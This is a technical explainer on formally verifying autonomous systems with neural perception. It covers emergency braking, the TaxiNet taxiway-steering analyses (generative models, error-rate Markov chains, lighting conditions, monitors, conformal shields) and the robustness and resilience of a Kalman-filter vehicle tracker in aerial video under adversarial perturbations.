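A backup with its own sensor would help but is not sufficient. In the first braking experiment, the radar covered the last 30 metres independently of the classifier, and the simulated car still crashed. ScenicProver's car also has a shield, a safety filter that Vin and colleagues proved always overrides the throttle when the reported distance is too short. Of the 5.41 percentage points missing from their guarantee, 4.41 come from the distance estimate and one from the assumption about the brakes.

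Zheng and colleagues nevertheless regard this kind of intervention during operation as a practical complement to testing and proof before deployment, particularly for systems too complex to verify completely. The monitor can compute which states the machine could reach in the next short interval as it runs, so it doesn't need a fixed formula. But they stress that a monitor can detect a violation only if it receives the relevant information. Testing can help engineers set the threshold for intervention, but a threshold set this way comes with no formal guarantee.

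### Foundation models and the conditions attached to a proof

Zheng and colleagues focus mainly on foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, such as models that process both images and language. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own. They propose that the model turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their relations, which other software can check and reason about. They argue against trying to prove an entire foundation model correct, because such models are too large and nobody can fully specify what they should do.

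In their view, a proof about one component helps to show that the system is safe only if engineers have also justified the proof's assumptions, the interfaces between components, and the transformations of information along the way. All three can go wrong in a braking system. The assumption that the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide fails for a motorcycle. An interface fails if the camera software measures distance from the windscreen and the controller expects it from the front bumper. That mismatch could easily produce the two-metre error in the example above. A transformation fails if the software turns "possibly a pedestrian" into "no pedestrian". The planner may then reason correctly from the information it receives but fail to account for a person who is on the road.

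Foundation models can also help with the verification itself, as long as an independent program checks their work. In the drone study, Claude Code wrote the Lean proofs in a few minutes, whereas the similarly complex braking proofs had taken the researchers a long time. Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but it can't check whether the contracts describe a real drone.

Zheng and colleagues warn against reducing proofs, test results and field observations to a single confidence score, because each supports a claim in a different way. ScenicProver produces a single probability, but it also prints the evidence behind it. Readers of the braking result can therefore see that the 99% figure for the brakes is an assumption and that nobody tested the radar's guarantee.

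## TaxiNet: steering an aircraft by camera

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. Boeing developed it for an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centre line, and researchers have since used it and similar networks to study closed-loop systems that contain a camera. Their methods all replace the camera with something simpler, such as a second network or a table of error rates, so each guarantee depends on how accurately the replacement represents the camera.

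### No equation for the camera

TaxiNet is a neural network with 24 layers that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. It outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*). A controller uses these two numbers to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. On 11,108 test images, the network's average errors were 1.2 metres in distance and 7.9 degrees in angle.

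Let s be the aircraft's position and heading, and let e be everything else that affects the picture, such as light, weather and skid marks. One step of the loop is then:

1. image = c(s, e)
2. estimate = N(image)
3. command = π(estimate)
4. next s = f(s, command)

Engineers know the network N and the controller π, and they have good equations f for the aircraft's motion, but nobody has a formula for the camera, c.

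*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established method for modelling the range of images a real system might encounter. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) think it makes no sense to prove anything about the camera mathematically, because engineers may not know all the conditions that affect an image, or how they affect it. Even a faster verifier would still need a description of every image the camera might record when the aircraft is two metres left of the line.

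### A generated image for every position

One solution is an image generator in place of the camera, the approach that Cai and colleagues later refined for emergency braking. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a simulated Cessna that taxies along a runway at 5 metres per second. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) Their steering network was much smaller than Boeing's but had the same task. They proceeded as follows:

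1. They took 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with the aircraft at random positions and headings along 200 metres of one runway. They reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the format that the steering network accepts.
2. They trained an image generator against an opponent, a network that learns to tell generated images from the originals. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading and two extra numbers, which vary details such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.
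3. Most verifiers need simple ReLU networks, so they trained one with four layers of 256 neurons to imitate the generator.
4. They fed the generator's output into the steering network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
5. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the lowest and highest steering angle that any generated image could cause. The equations of motion then gave the cells that the aircraft could reach next.

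The runway extends 10 metres on either side of its centre line. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if the initial heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably have no room to turn. If the initial heading error is below ten degrees, the aircraft is near the centre line after 16 seconds and stays there. The proof holds however the two extra numbers change from one step to the next, so it covers every sequence of generated images.

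The proof does not cover images that the generator cannot produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. In doing so, they found that one version of the generator seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line. The version they used came much closer to the training images but did not reproduce them exactly, and the proof does not cover images that only resemble a generated one. Some generated images also contained artefacts, so they cut the range of the two extra numbers by a fifth before the final analysis.

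The training images came from the X-Plane simulator, so even a perfect generator would have reproduced simulated images rather than real views of an airport. Cai and colleagues add that the original images were 200 by 360 pixels in colour, so each had 216,000 values instead of 128.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses geometry instead of a learned generator to model how the image changes with the state. This makes it possible to bound all the images that correspond to a set of states, without relying on how well a generator has learned. But Katz and colleagues had already criticized earlier geometric methods on the grounds that complicated real scenes often have no exact mapping from state to image. For example, geometry that predicts where a painted line will appear in the image can't predict how the line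 will look on wet tarmac.

### Error rates instead of images

Păsăreanu and colleagues modeled the system without images, replacing the camera and TaxiNet with a table that gives the probability of each estimate in each true state. The probabilities come from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gave each estimate for each true state. Developers routinely compute such matrices, and the size of the network doesn't affect the analysis.

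They divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into left, straight (within about 12 degrees of the centre line) and right. The table for headings is:

| True heading | Images | Estimate: left | Estimate: straight | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

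The loop then becomes a Markov chain, a model that moves from each state to the next with fixed probabilities. The program PRISM computes the total probability of all paths that end in a failure. One query, with a limit of 30 steps, took less than a tenth of a second.

A reduced version that tracks only the heading is small enough to work out by hand. The aircraft starts out pointing straight. The controller turns right if the estimate is "left", turns left if it is "right", and otherwise goes straight. Each turn changes the heading by one range. If the aircraft already points right and turns right again, it exceeds the 35-degree limit.

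- Step 1: with a probability of 30.4%, the estimate is "left". The controller turns right, and the aircraft now points right.
- Step 2: if the aircraft points right, the controller straightens it with a probability of 51.6%. With a probability of 37.7%, the estimate is "straight" and the heading stays the same. With a probability of 10.7%, the estimate is "left" and the aircraft turns past the limit. The probability of failure so far is 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3%.
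- Step 3: the aircraft points right with a probability of 32.0%, because it either failed to straighten or has only just turned. Another 0.320 × 0.107, or 3.4%, of runs fail, for a total of 6.7%.

After five steps, the total is 13.3%. The rates are this high partly because the model is coarse, so a single wrong command changes the heading by a whole range.

### If the same error returns in every frame

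This calculation draws a new error at every step, but on a real taxiway errors are likely to persist from one frame to the next, as in the earlier example of the two detectors. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the test images are independent samples and that the conditions they represent do not change over time.

Suppose instead that, within one run, the network gives the same answer whenever the aircraft has the same heading. Across many runs, its answers still follow the table. Both cases have the same confusion matrix, but the results differ:

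| Step | Past the 35-degree limit: independent errors | Past the limit: persistent errors | Pointing right ever since step 1: independent errors | Pointing right ever since step 1: persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 0.6% | 11.5% |

If errors persist, the aircraft either passes the limit at the second step or never does. But 11.5% of runs get stuck pointing right, because the estimate is "straight" every time. In the full model, each step spent pointing right also moves the aircraft one strip to the right, so it leaves the taxiway at the third step unless the position estimate prompts a correction. Persistent errors therefore make passing the limit rarer but leaving the taxiway more common. Averaging over several frames, as an estimator with memory does, would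 reduce independent errors but not an error that is the same in every frame.

Persistence also weakens a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. They used TaxiNet's last layers to derive rules that flag likely errors. If an image fails this check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. In the test set, 17.9% of images failed. Headings were correct for 76% of the remaining images, compared with 70% of all images, and the safeguard made the modelled system safer. The model gives a very small probability of aborting, as expected if failures are independent, since 0.179¹⁰ is about one in 30 million. But if an image fails because the taxiway is dark, the next nine will probably fail too.

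The zero in the table is another weak point. It means the model assigns no probability to the network estimating "right" when the aircraft points left. But finding no such error in 2,101 independent images shows only that the error rate is below about 0.14%, with 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues did compute confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but they ignored errors that never occurred in the data. They also had to restrict the model to a horizon of four because longer runs exceeded their two-hour time limit.

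### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, addressed one cause of persistent errors, lighting. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark sets and made a separate table for each. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Among the dark images in which the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight, the network classified 499 correctly but 621 as on the line and pointing left.

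They then analysed runs made up of two stretches of 20 steps each. Failure again means leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

| Lighting | Start centred and straight | Start in the middle three strips | Start in the far right strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
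| All images pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

These are worst-case probabilities. Each starting condition holds with at least 90% probability, and the remaining 10% may be as unfavourable as possible.

Pooling the bright and dark images treats the lighting as if it were chosen at random at every step. For a centred start, this gives a failure probability of 30.7%. If the two sets together make up the 11,108 images of the earlier study, the accuracy figures imply that about 43% are bright. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, about 33% would fail, so the pooled figure is a reasonable average. But an operator who saw only that figure would not know that the risk is 3% in bright conditions and 55% in dark ones, and that using the system only in good light therefore makes it far safer.

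Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for runs of any length. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely states that, if it holds at the start of a stretch, limits the probability of failure during that stretch to ε and holds again at the end, provided the aircraft has not failed. The probability of failure within k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light they proved this with ε = 0.01, so the bound after ten stretches is 9.6%. For bright and dark stretches in any order they proved it with ε = 0.306, so the bound after ten stretches is 97%, which is too high to guarantee much.

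The method analyses each kind of stretch once and reuses the result, so longer runs take little extra time. The preparation for TaxiNet took about 80 seconds, while PRISM on its own took 482 seconds for a run of 64 bright stretches.

The second example is a simulated model racing car that senses the track with a laser, and the stretches are track segments. When the car started centred and facing forward, the worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% for four right turns, 33.8% for four left turns and zero for any number of straight segments. The zero again depends on the test data, because the model leaves out errors that did not occur there. The controller is also always given the correct segment type.

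Watson and colleagues warn that the absolute numbers are unreliable because the models are coarse. Their analysis still treats errors as independent within each lighting condition, although a wet patch of tarmac could cause a persistent error in bright light too.

### What the controller needs from the camera

All these results are probabilities, and they change with the network's error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, instead work out which estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whatever camera or network they come from:

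1. They model the controller and the aircraft with a finite number of states and check that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is correct.
2. They then let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and work backwards from the failures to find every sequence of estimates that leads to one.
3. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption. In the model, the aircraft is safe with a given network if and only if the network's estimates always satisfy this assumption.

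The assumption tolerates many errors. Suppose the taxiway has three strips and the aircraft is in the right one, pointing right. Three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: "right strip, pointing right", "right strip, pointing straight" and "centre strip, pointing right". Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left. The project's industrial partner uses conditions like this to help write requirements for the network.

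Proving that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption would again require a model of the camera, so Păsăreanu and colleagues turn the assumption into a monitor. The monitor checks the estimates during operation and stops the system before a dangerous sequence is complete.

The monitor can guarantee safety in the model without receiving the aircraft's true position. The modelled aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the commands determine where it is. With three strips, the monitor has seven states, which match the seven combinations of position and heading that occur in the model. In effect, it navigates by dead reckoning, and one could steer the modelled aircraft without a camera. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a slipping tyre would make the monitor's estimate of the position wrong.

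Even with 101 strips, the monitor has only 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model of the controller and aircraft, and it took 82 seconds to compute. But it interrupts the system often. With TaxiNet's measured error rates, the probability that the monitor has stopped the aircraft approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

### Contracts fitted to data

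Hsieh and colleagues combine a safety condition of this kind with measurements. They studied a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between crop rows, both in simulation. Their method produces what later work calls a perception contract, which gives the set of estimates that the controller can safely receive for each true state.

A regression on the network's outputs estimates what the network typically reports in each state, including any systematic bias, and this becomes the centre of the set for that state. A program then analyses the controller's code to find the largest set around that centre that keeps the vehicle safe. Finally, Hsieh and colleagues measure how often the real network's estimates fall inside the sets.

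How well the network fits its contract depends on the requirement. Suppose a controller moves a car towards the centre of its lane by half the estimated offset, and the car is 0.1 metres to the right of the centre. If the car must never get further from the centre, the contract allows estimates between 0 and 0.4 metres. If the car only has to stay within one metre of the centre, the contract allows estimates between −1.8 and 2.2 metres. An ordinary network would often violate the stricter contract when the car is nearly centred. Hsieh and colleagues also attribute the poor match in some states to their strong requirement. With finer sets, a narrower range of conditions or a different requirement, the match could exceed 90%.

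The proof covers only a vehicle whose estimates always stay inside the sets, so a match of 90% does not mean that the vehicle is safe 90% of the time. An estimate outside the sets may be harmless or may cause a crash, and as Watson and colleagues point out, the contract does not quantify that risk.

### Sets of estimates with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible states. In the simplest version, engineers run the network on calibration images whose true states they know and record the probability it assigns to each image's true state. With 825 images and a target of 95%, they take the 785th highest of these probabilities as a threshold. For a new image, the set contains every state whose probability reaches the threshold. This set includes the true state with a probability of at least 95% if the new image and the calibration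 images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when they are all random draws from the same source.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use such sets in a shield that allows a command only if it is acceptable for every state in the set. They tested this with 5,500 images from a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. Higher coverage made failures rarer, but it also made the sets larger, so the robot more often had no acceptable command and got stuck. With 95% coverage, the robot could complete more runs than with a shield that relies on a single estimate, but with 99% or 99.5% it completed fewer because it got stuck so often.

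The closed loop undermines exchangeability. The calibration data come from a robot without the shield, but the shield changes which commands the robot carries out and therefore which images it records. Scarbro and colleagues suggest, as future work, collecting new calibration data with the shield in place and repeating the process. They do not claim a guarantee for the complete loop.

Even when the images are exchangeable, coverage is an average over them. If 5% of images are dark and the set is wrong for every one of them, coverage can still be 95%. Some researchers use conformal bounds that vary with the state, which would help only if the state included the lighting. Coverage also applies to single images rather than whole runs. With 95% coverage, the probability that every set in a run of 30 images contains the true state is 21% if misses are independent, and 95% if each run's sets are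 either all right or all wrong.

### What each guarantee is relative to

| Method | What the guarantee is relative to | Assumption about errors in successive frames |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator | The images that the generator can produce | None |
| Error rates | A test set that represents the conditions of use | Independent, given the state and any modelled lighting |
| Weakest assumption | A model of the controller and the aircraft's motion | None |
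| Perception contract | Estimates inside the sets, which the network meets only in part | None |
| Conformal sets | Calibration images exchangeable with those in use | Not covered, because the guarantee is for single images |

A proof that makes no assumption about successive errors must allow for the worst sequence, which is why the monitor stops the aircraft so often and some contracts are so strict. Using error rates gives a less pessimistic result but requires the right data. The bright and dark images show that even a large test set from the manufacturer can mix conditions that engineers should analyse separately.

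A verifier cannot check whether the test images resemble those the aircraft will record at another airport. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes this check in its method. The method builds a model of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee, and then tests offline whether the guarantee holds in the setting where the system will operate. Engineers can then find a mismatch before the first run, but only if they already have data from the new setting.

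## A vehicle tracker in aerial video: state estimation verified as a system

None of the closed-loop analyses discussed so far included a Kalman filter. Researchers have analysed one together with a perception network, in a tracker that follows a single vehicle through aerial video. They asked how much an attacker must change the images to make the tracker lose the vehicle, and whether the tracker then finds it again. The search covers all the tracker's possible responses within set limits, but it relies on estimates of how hard the network is to fool, so the result is not a proof.

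Wei Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*, found little earlier research on the safety of whole learning-enabled systems and apparently none on state estimation. They argue that the methods for emergency braking do not carry over to the tracker. In the braking system, the classifier and the other components share a single value, whereas the tracker's networks send the filter a list of detections that changes from frame to frame, and the filter has to pick one.

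### From pixels to a list of vehicles

The video comes from a public 2009 dataset, recorded by a camera system with six sensors that covers about 35 square kilometres. Each frame has 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, so a pixel covers about half a metre and a car is less than ten pixels long. The dataset contains 1,025 frames, recorded at 1.25 frames per second, with every vehicle marked by hand. Half the frames are for training and half for testing.

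Cars this small look much like any other blob, so a detector that relies on appearance gives many false alarms. The tracker's detector searches for movement instead:

1. It aligns the previous four or five frames with the current one, to compensate for the motion of the camera, and combines them into a background image.
2. It subtracts the background from the current frame. Any group of pixels that differs enough is a candidate. Many candidates are false, because of poor alignment, changes in the light, or tall buildings and trees that seem to shift as the camera moves.
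3. A neural network looks at a window of 21 by 21 pixels around each candidate, in the current frame and the three before it, and classifies the window as containing a moving vehicle or not.
4. A large candidate may contain several vehicles, and two candidates close together may be parts of one. In these cases, a second network takes a window of 45 by 45 pixels and produces a coarse map whose bright points mark the individual vehicles.

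The output is a list of positions without names. Nothing in it shows which vehicle is the one the tracker has been following.

### The Kalman filter in equations

A user marks a starting point, and from then on the filter maintains an estimate s and a covariance matrix P, which describes the uncertainty of the estimate. The estimate consists of four numbers, the vehicle's position in pixels and its velocity in pixels per frame, each along two axes. For every frame k, the filter first makes a prediction:

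ŝₖ = F sₖ₋₁

P̂ₖ = F Pₖ₋₁ Fᵀ + Q

It then corrects the prediction with a detected position zₖ:

yₖ = zₖ − H ŝₖ

Sₖ = H P̂ₖ Hᵀ + R

Kₖ = P̂ₖ Hᵀ Sₖ⁻¹

sₖ = ŝₖ + Kₖ yₖ

Pₖ = (I − Kₖ H) P̂ₖ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A hat marks a prediction, before the filter has used the new detection. ᵀ transposes a matrix, ⁻¹ inverts it, and I is the identity matrix.
- F is the model of motion. It adds the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged, so it assumes that the vehicle drives straight on at a constant speed.
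- Q is the uncertainty that each frame adds because real vehicles turn, brake and accelerate.
- H picks the position out of the estimate, since the detector does not measure velocity.
- R is the variance of the detector's error. Huang and colleagues assume a standard deviation of five pixels along each axis.
- yₖ is the gap between the detected and the predicted position, and Sₖ is the variance that the filter expects this gap to have.
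- Kₖ, the gain, determines how far the filter moves its estimate towards the detection.

With the published settings and one frame as the unit of time, the position gain settles at about two thirds. A detection ten pixels ahead of the prediction then moves the estimated position forward by 6.7 pixels and raises the estimated speed by about 3.5 pixels per frame.

The detection zₖ affects the estimate but does not appear in the equations for P, S or K, so the uncertainty shrinks by the same amount whether the detection belongs to the right vehicle or the wrong one.

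### How two missed frames lead to the wrong car

The filter needs one detection from the list. Engineers call this choice data association, and the tracker makes it in the simplest way, by taking the detection nearest to the predicted position. It accepts this detection only if it lies inside a gate, a search area around the prediction:

√(yₖᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ yₖ) ≤ 2

The left side is the gap measured in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance). If detection errors had the assumed size, this gate would reject about 14% of correct detections. A wider gate would reject fewer but accept more detections of neighbouring vehicles.

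If the gate contains no detection, the filter skips the correction. P then keeps growing, and so do S and the gate. The published settings give these sizes:

| Frames missed in a row | Radius of the gate (pixels) | Radius of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 9 |
| 1 | 25 | 13 |
| 2 | 34 | 18 |
| 3 | 45 | 24 |
| 4 | 57 | 31 |

After four missed frames, or just over three seconds, the gate covers eleven times its normal area. The tracker stops tracking the vehicle when the uncertainty exceeds a preset limit.

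Suppose the target has another car 22 pixels (12 metres) in front of it, driving at the same speed, and the detector misses the target twice:

1. In the first frame, the other car is outside the 17-pixel gate. The filter finds nothing and skips the correction.
2. In the second frame, the gate has grown to 25 pixels, so the other car is inside. The filter uses its position, which moves the estimate 18 pixels forward and raises the estimated speed by about 7.6 pixels per frame.
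3. In the third frame, the detector works again and finds both cars. But the filter now predicts a position 26 pixels ahead of the target and only four pixels from the other car, so it picks the other car again.

From then on, the tracker follows the wrong vehicle even though every detection is correct. Its uncertainty is back to about normal because it has received a detection in every frame since the second.

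### A graph of everything the filter might do

To verify the tracker, Huang and colleagues modeled it as a graph. Each state in the graph is a pair (sₖ, Pₖ), an estimate with its covariance matrix. Each state has one transition for every detection the filter might use in the next frame, and the Kalman equations give the resulting state. If there is no detection to use, the filter moves to its prediction. A path through the graph is one possible track.

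An attacker chooses the path by hiding vehicles from the network. To make the filter use the third-nearest detection, the attacker has to hide the nearest two. Each transition has a payoff, which is the total size of the image changes that make the network output "no vehicle" for the hidden vehicles. If hiding the nearest vehicle takes a change of size 3 and hiding the next one takes a change of size 4, the transition that uses the second-nearest detection has a payoff of 3 and the one that uses the third-nearest has a payoff of 7. Huang and colleagues call the result a payoff and partially-ordered labelled transition system. It is partially ordered because nearer vehicles have to be hidden first.

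The TaxiNet analyses needed a substitute for the camera, but recorded video is sufficient for this model because the tracker does not steer anything. Its estimate affects where it searches next, but not what the next frame shows.

The detector's design also keeps the graph small. Only moving objects reach the network, and only those inside the gate can affect the filter, so an attacker has few options at each step. In one example, Huang and colleagues hid the three nearest vehicles with an attack effort of 10.47, then hid a fourth, which raised the total to 20.58. The filter switched to the most distant detection in its gate, but the track deviated little more than before. The filter rejects any position outside the gate, however much effort an attacker puts into a single frame.

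### Robustness and resilience as two minimisation problems

Let ρ be the original track and ρ′ the track under attack. Let d(k) be the distance between them at step k, e the last step, and φ(ρ′) the total cost of the attack. Huang and colleagues define two properties:

| | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | φ(ρ′), the cost of the attack | The largest d(k) along the track |
| Among tracks for which | d(0) + d(1) + … + d(e) > 120 | d(e) > 1 |
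| Meaning of the result | The cheapest attack that pushes the track too far off in total | The smallest maximum deviation from which the tracker does not recover |

The limits of 120 and 1 are empirical choices that a user can change. The distances are presumably in pixels. The formula in the 2020 version compares image patches instead of positions, but the explanation and the size of the numbers fit positions. If the smallest successful attack is larger than a threshold θ, the tracker counts as robust up to θ.

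The two properties coincide for a network that classifies single images, because it gives one answer per image and has no chance to recover from a wrong one. In the tracker, resilience is a separate property only because the filter carries information from one frame to the next, so a test of the network alone cannot measure it.

The terms "robustness" and "resilience" can cause confusion between fields. In the IEEE's standard vocabulary for software engineering, robustness concerns how well a system functions when its inputs are invalid, but the tracker's inputs under attack are valid images with small changes. The vocabulary has no entry for resilience. Huang and colleagues recommend that machine learning researchers align their definitions with those of software engineers.

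They prove that verifying robustness is NP-complete, as it is for a single network. Checking one attack is quick because it takes only a run of the filter, but the number of possible attacks grows exponentially. With five options per frame, an attack on three frames can produce 125 tracks, and an attack on ten frames almost ten million. Different paths rarely lead to the same state, because the estimate depends on every detection the filter has used, so a program can seldom save work by merging them. The task also resembles the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete too, since the attacker looks for the smallest set of steps whose deviations add up to more than a limit.

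The program therefore tries every option:

1. It runs the tracker without an attack to obtain the original track.
2. It goes back to the last state before the attack, lists the detections that the filter could use in the next frame, and computes the new state for each.
3. It repeats this from each of the new states until the attack ends.
4. It continues every track to the last frame with no further attack.
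5. It keeps the tracks that exceed the limit and reports the lowest cost among them or, for resilience, the smallest maximum deviation.

### Seventeen tracks in one scene

The main published result concerns a single vehicle over 20 steps, which is 16 seconds of video, with an attack at steps 6, 7 and 8. The search found 17 possible tracks, including the original. These nine show the range:

| Track | Cost | Total deviation | Largest deviation | Final deviation | Total above 120? | Recovers? |
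|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (no attack) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | – |
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 | No | Yes |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 12.56 | 138.37 | 29.91 | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |
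| 1 | 20.32 | 529.99 | 53.65 | 53.65 | Yes | No |

Eight of the 17 tracks exceed the limit on total deviation. Of these, Track 11 requires the smallest perturbation, 6.81, which is the result for robustness. Six tracks never recover, and the smallest maximum deviation among them is 53.65, which is the result for resilience. Of the tracks that do recover, Track 5 has the largest maximum deviation, 30.51.

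An attack with a higher cost can do less damage. Track 3 has nearly twice the cost of Track 11 but hardly leaves the original path. The cost of Track 9 is exactly the sum of the costs of Tracks 10 and 11, which suggests that it combines the two attacks. If so, hiding more vehicles helped the tracker recover, since Track 11 never recovers and Track 9 does. The system can therefore perform better when the network is fooled more often, and counting the network's errors would not reveal this.

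In Track 16, the filter ends up 937 pixels, or about 500 metres, from its target. This gap opens in roughly nine seconds, a relative speed of about 200 kilometres per hour, so the filter is probably following an oncoming vehicle on a fast road. In Tracks 1 and 11, the final distance is only about 29 metres, which would be consistent with following a nearby vehicle travelling in much the same direction.

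Tracks 5 and 6 show how the two properties differ, because they exceed the limit on total deviation but still return to the target. If that limit were 140 instead of 120, however, both tracks would pass the total deviation test, and the same six tracks would fail both tests. The two main results are less sensitive to the limits. The smallest attack is the same for any limit on total deviation between 25 and 530, and the resilience value is the same for any limit on final deviation between 0.1 and 53.

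Two other tracks that Huang and colleagues compare step by step show the difference between robustness and resilience more clearly. The first never deviates by more than a set limit, but its deviation is still growing when the recording ends, so they call it robust but not resilient. On a longer recording, it might well have crossed the limit. The second exceeds the limit at step 9 and then returns to the original track, so they call it resilient but not robust.

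Recovery depends partly on where the wrong vehicle is going. In another scene, an attack on a single frame, at a cost of 6.49, made the filter use the position of a car in the opposite lane. The tracker returned to its target within four steps. One wrong position did not reverse the filter's velocity estimate, so the tracker kept searching in the original direction while the oncoming car drove away. If both cars drive at 50 kilometres per hour, the oncoming one is about 40 pixels further back by the next frame, well outside the gate, while the target is only about one lane's width from the prediction. A car travelling alongside the target is more dangerous because it is still inside the gate in the next frame.

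### A separate filter for each neighbour

Huang and colleagues then changed the design in two ways. The first was to give the vehicles near the target Kalman filters of their own, which they call joint filters. For each frame, the new tracker works as follows:

1. Every filter, including the target's, predicts where its vehicle will be.
2. The program calculates how likely each detection is under each prediction and sorts the pairs from most to least likely.
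3. It assigns detections in this order. Each filter gets at most one detection, each detection goes to at most one filter, and the gates still apply.
4. A leftover detection close to the target may be a new vehicle. If there was another leftover detection nearby in the previous frame, the program starts a filter for it and uses the distance between the two detections as its first estimate of the velocity.
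5. It deletes the filters of vehicles that have moved far away from the target.

In the earlier example, the car 22 pixels in front would have its own filter, with a prediction close to the car's true position. The detection in the second frame would be assigned to that filter. The target's filter would have no detection to use, so it would skip the correction again and continue along its predicted path until the detector found the target.

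The second change was a monitor for the filter's uncertainty. The uncertainty falls and then levels off while the filter receives detections. It jumps when a detection is missing, and the monitor reports the jump as a possible attack.

Neither change is sufficient alone. In dense traffic, the monitor misses the worst attacks because a filter's uncertainty is as low when it follows the wrong car as when it follows the right one. The joint filters prevent the wrong match but leave the target's filter without a detection, so its prediction becomes less accurate with every frame. The two changes work better together because the joint filters turn a wrong match into a missing one, which the monitor can recognise.

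In the scene with 17 tracks, the two changes removed all 16 attacked tracks and left only the original. Huang and colleagues therefore report the minimum effort needed for a successful attack as infinite. This result does not depend on the effort estimates, because the search includes every vehicle the attacker could hide, however much effort that would take.

The joint filters worked very well while the target drove straight, but less well in bends, because they always predict a straight path. A car that turns with a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared is about nine metres, or 16 pixels, from that path after three frames. In dense traffic, another vehicle could easily be closer to the predicted position than the target is.

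### Why resilience did not improve

The values for resilience stayed at 53.65 and 30.51. But if no attacked track is left, no track fails to recover, so by the definition the smallest such deviation should also be infinite. Here Huang and colleagues evidently ask instead whether the tracker would recover if something had already moved it to the wrong vehicle.

In the new design, the joint filters and the monitor make a switch less likely, but they don't help the tracker find its target again after one, because neither stores anything that would identify it. The filter's only record of its vehicle is an estimated position and velocity, and after the switch these describe another vehicle. To recover the right one, the tracker would need more information, such as the vehicle's appearance or a map of the roads. Huang and colleagues leave this to future work. Appearance will be hard to use when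 a car is less than ten pixels long.

### How far the guarantee extends

The search is exhaustive, but the sizes of the image changes it uses come from two programs that look for ways to fool a network. DeepFool estimates where the boundary between "vehicle" and "no vehicle" lies, moves the image towards it, and repeats this until the network's answer changes. DeepConcolic is the test generator from the work on neuron coverage. Both programs find a change that fools the network, but neither shows that it is the smallest one.

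An attack with a cost of 6.81 therefore exists, at least by this way of adding up costs, but one with a lower cost may also exist. If somebody found a way to produce Track 11 at a cost of 5, the claim that the tracker withstands every attack below 6.81 would be false. The 2020 version calls the costs minimal because they come from the best available attack. A guarantee instead needs a lower bound, a cost below which no attack can hide the vehicle.

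Component-level verification could provide this number, because a proof of local robustness gives a lower bound on how much the image must change to hide a vehicle. Such proofs should be feasible, since the first network takes only 1,764 pixel values, far fewer than the largest network in VNN-COMP takes. The same search could then add up the proved bounds instead of the estimates, and results like those in VNN-COMP would be used directly in a proof about a system.

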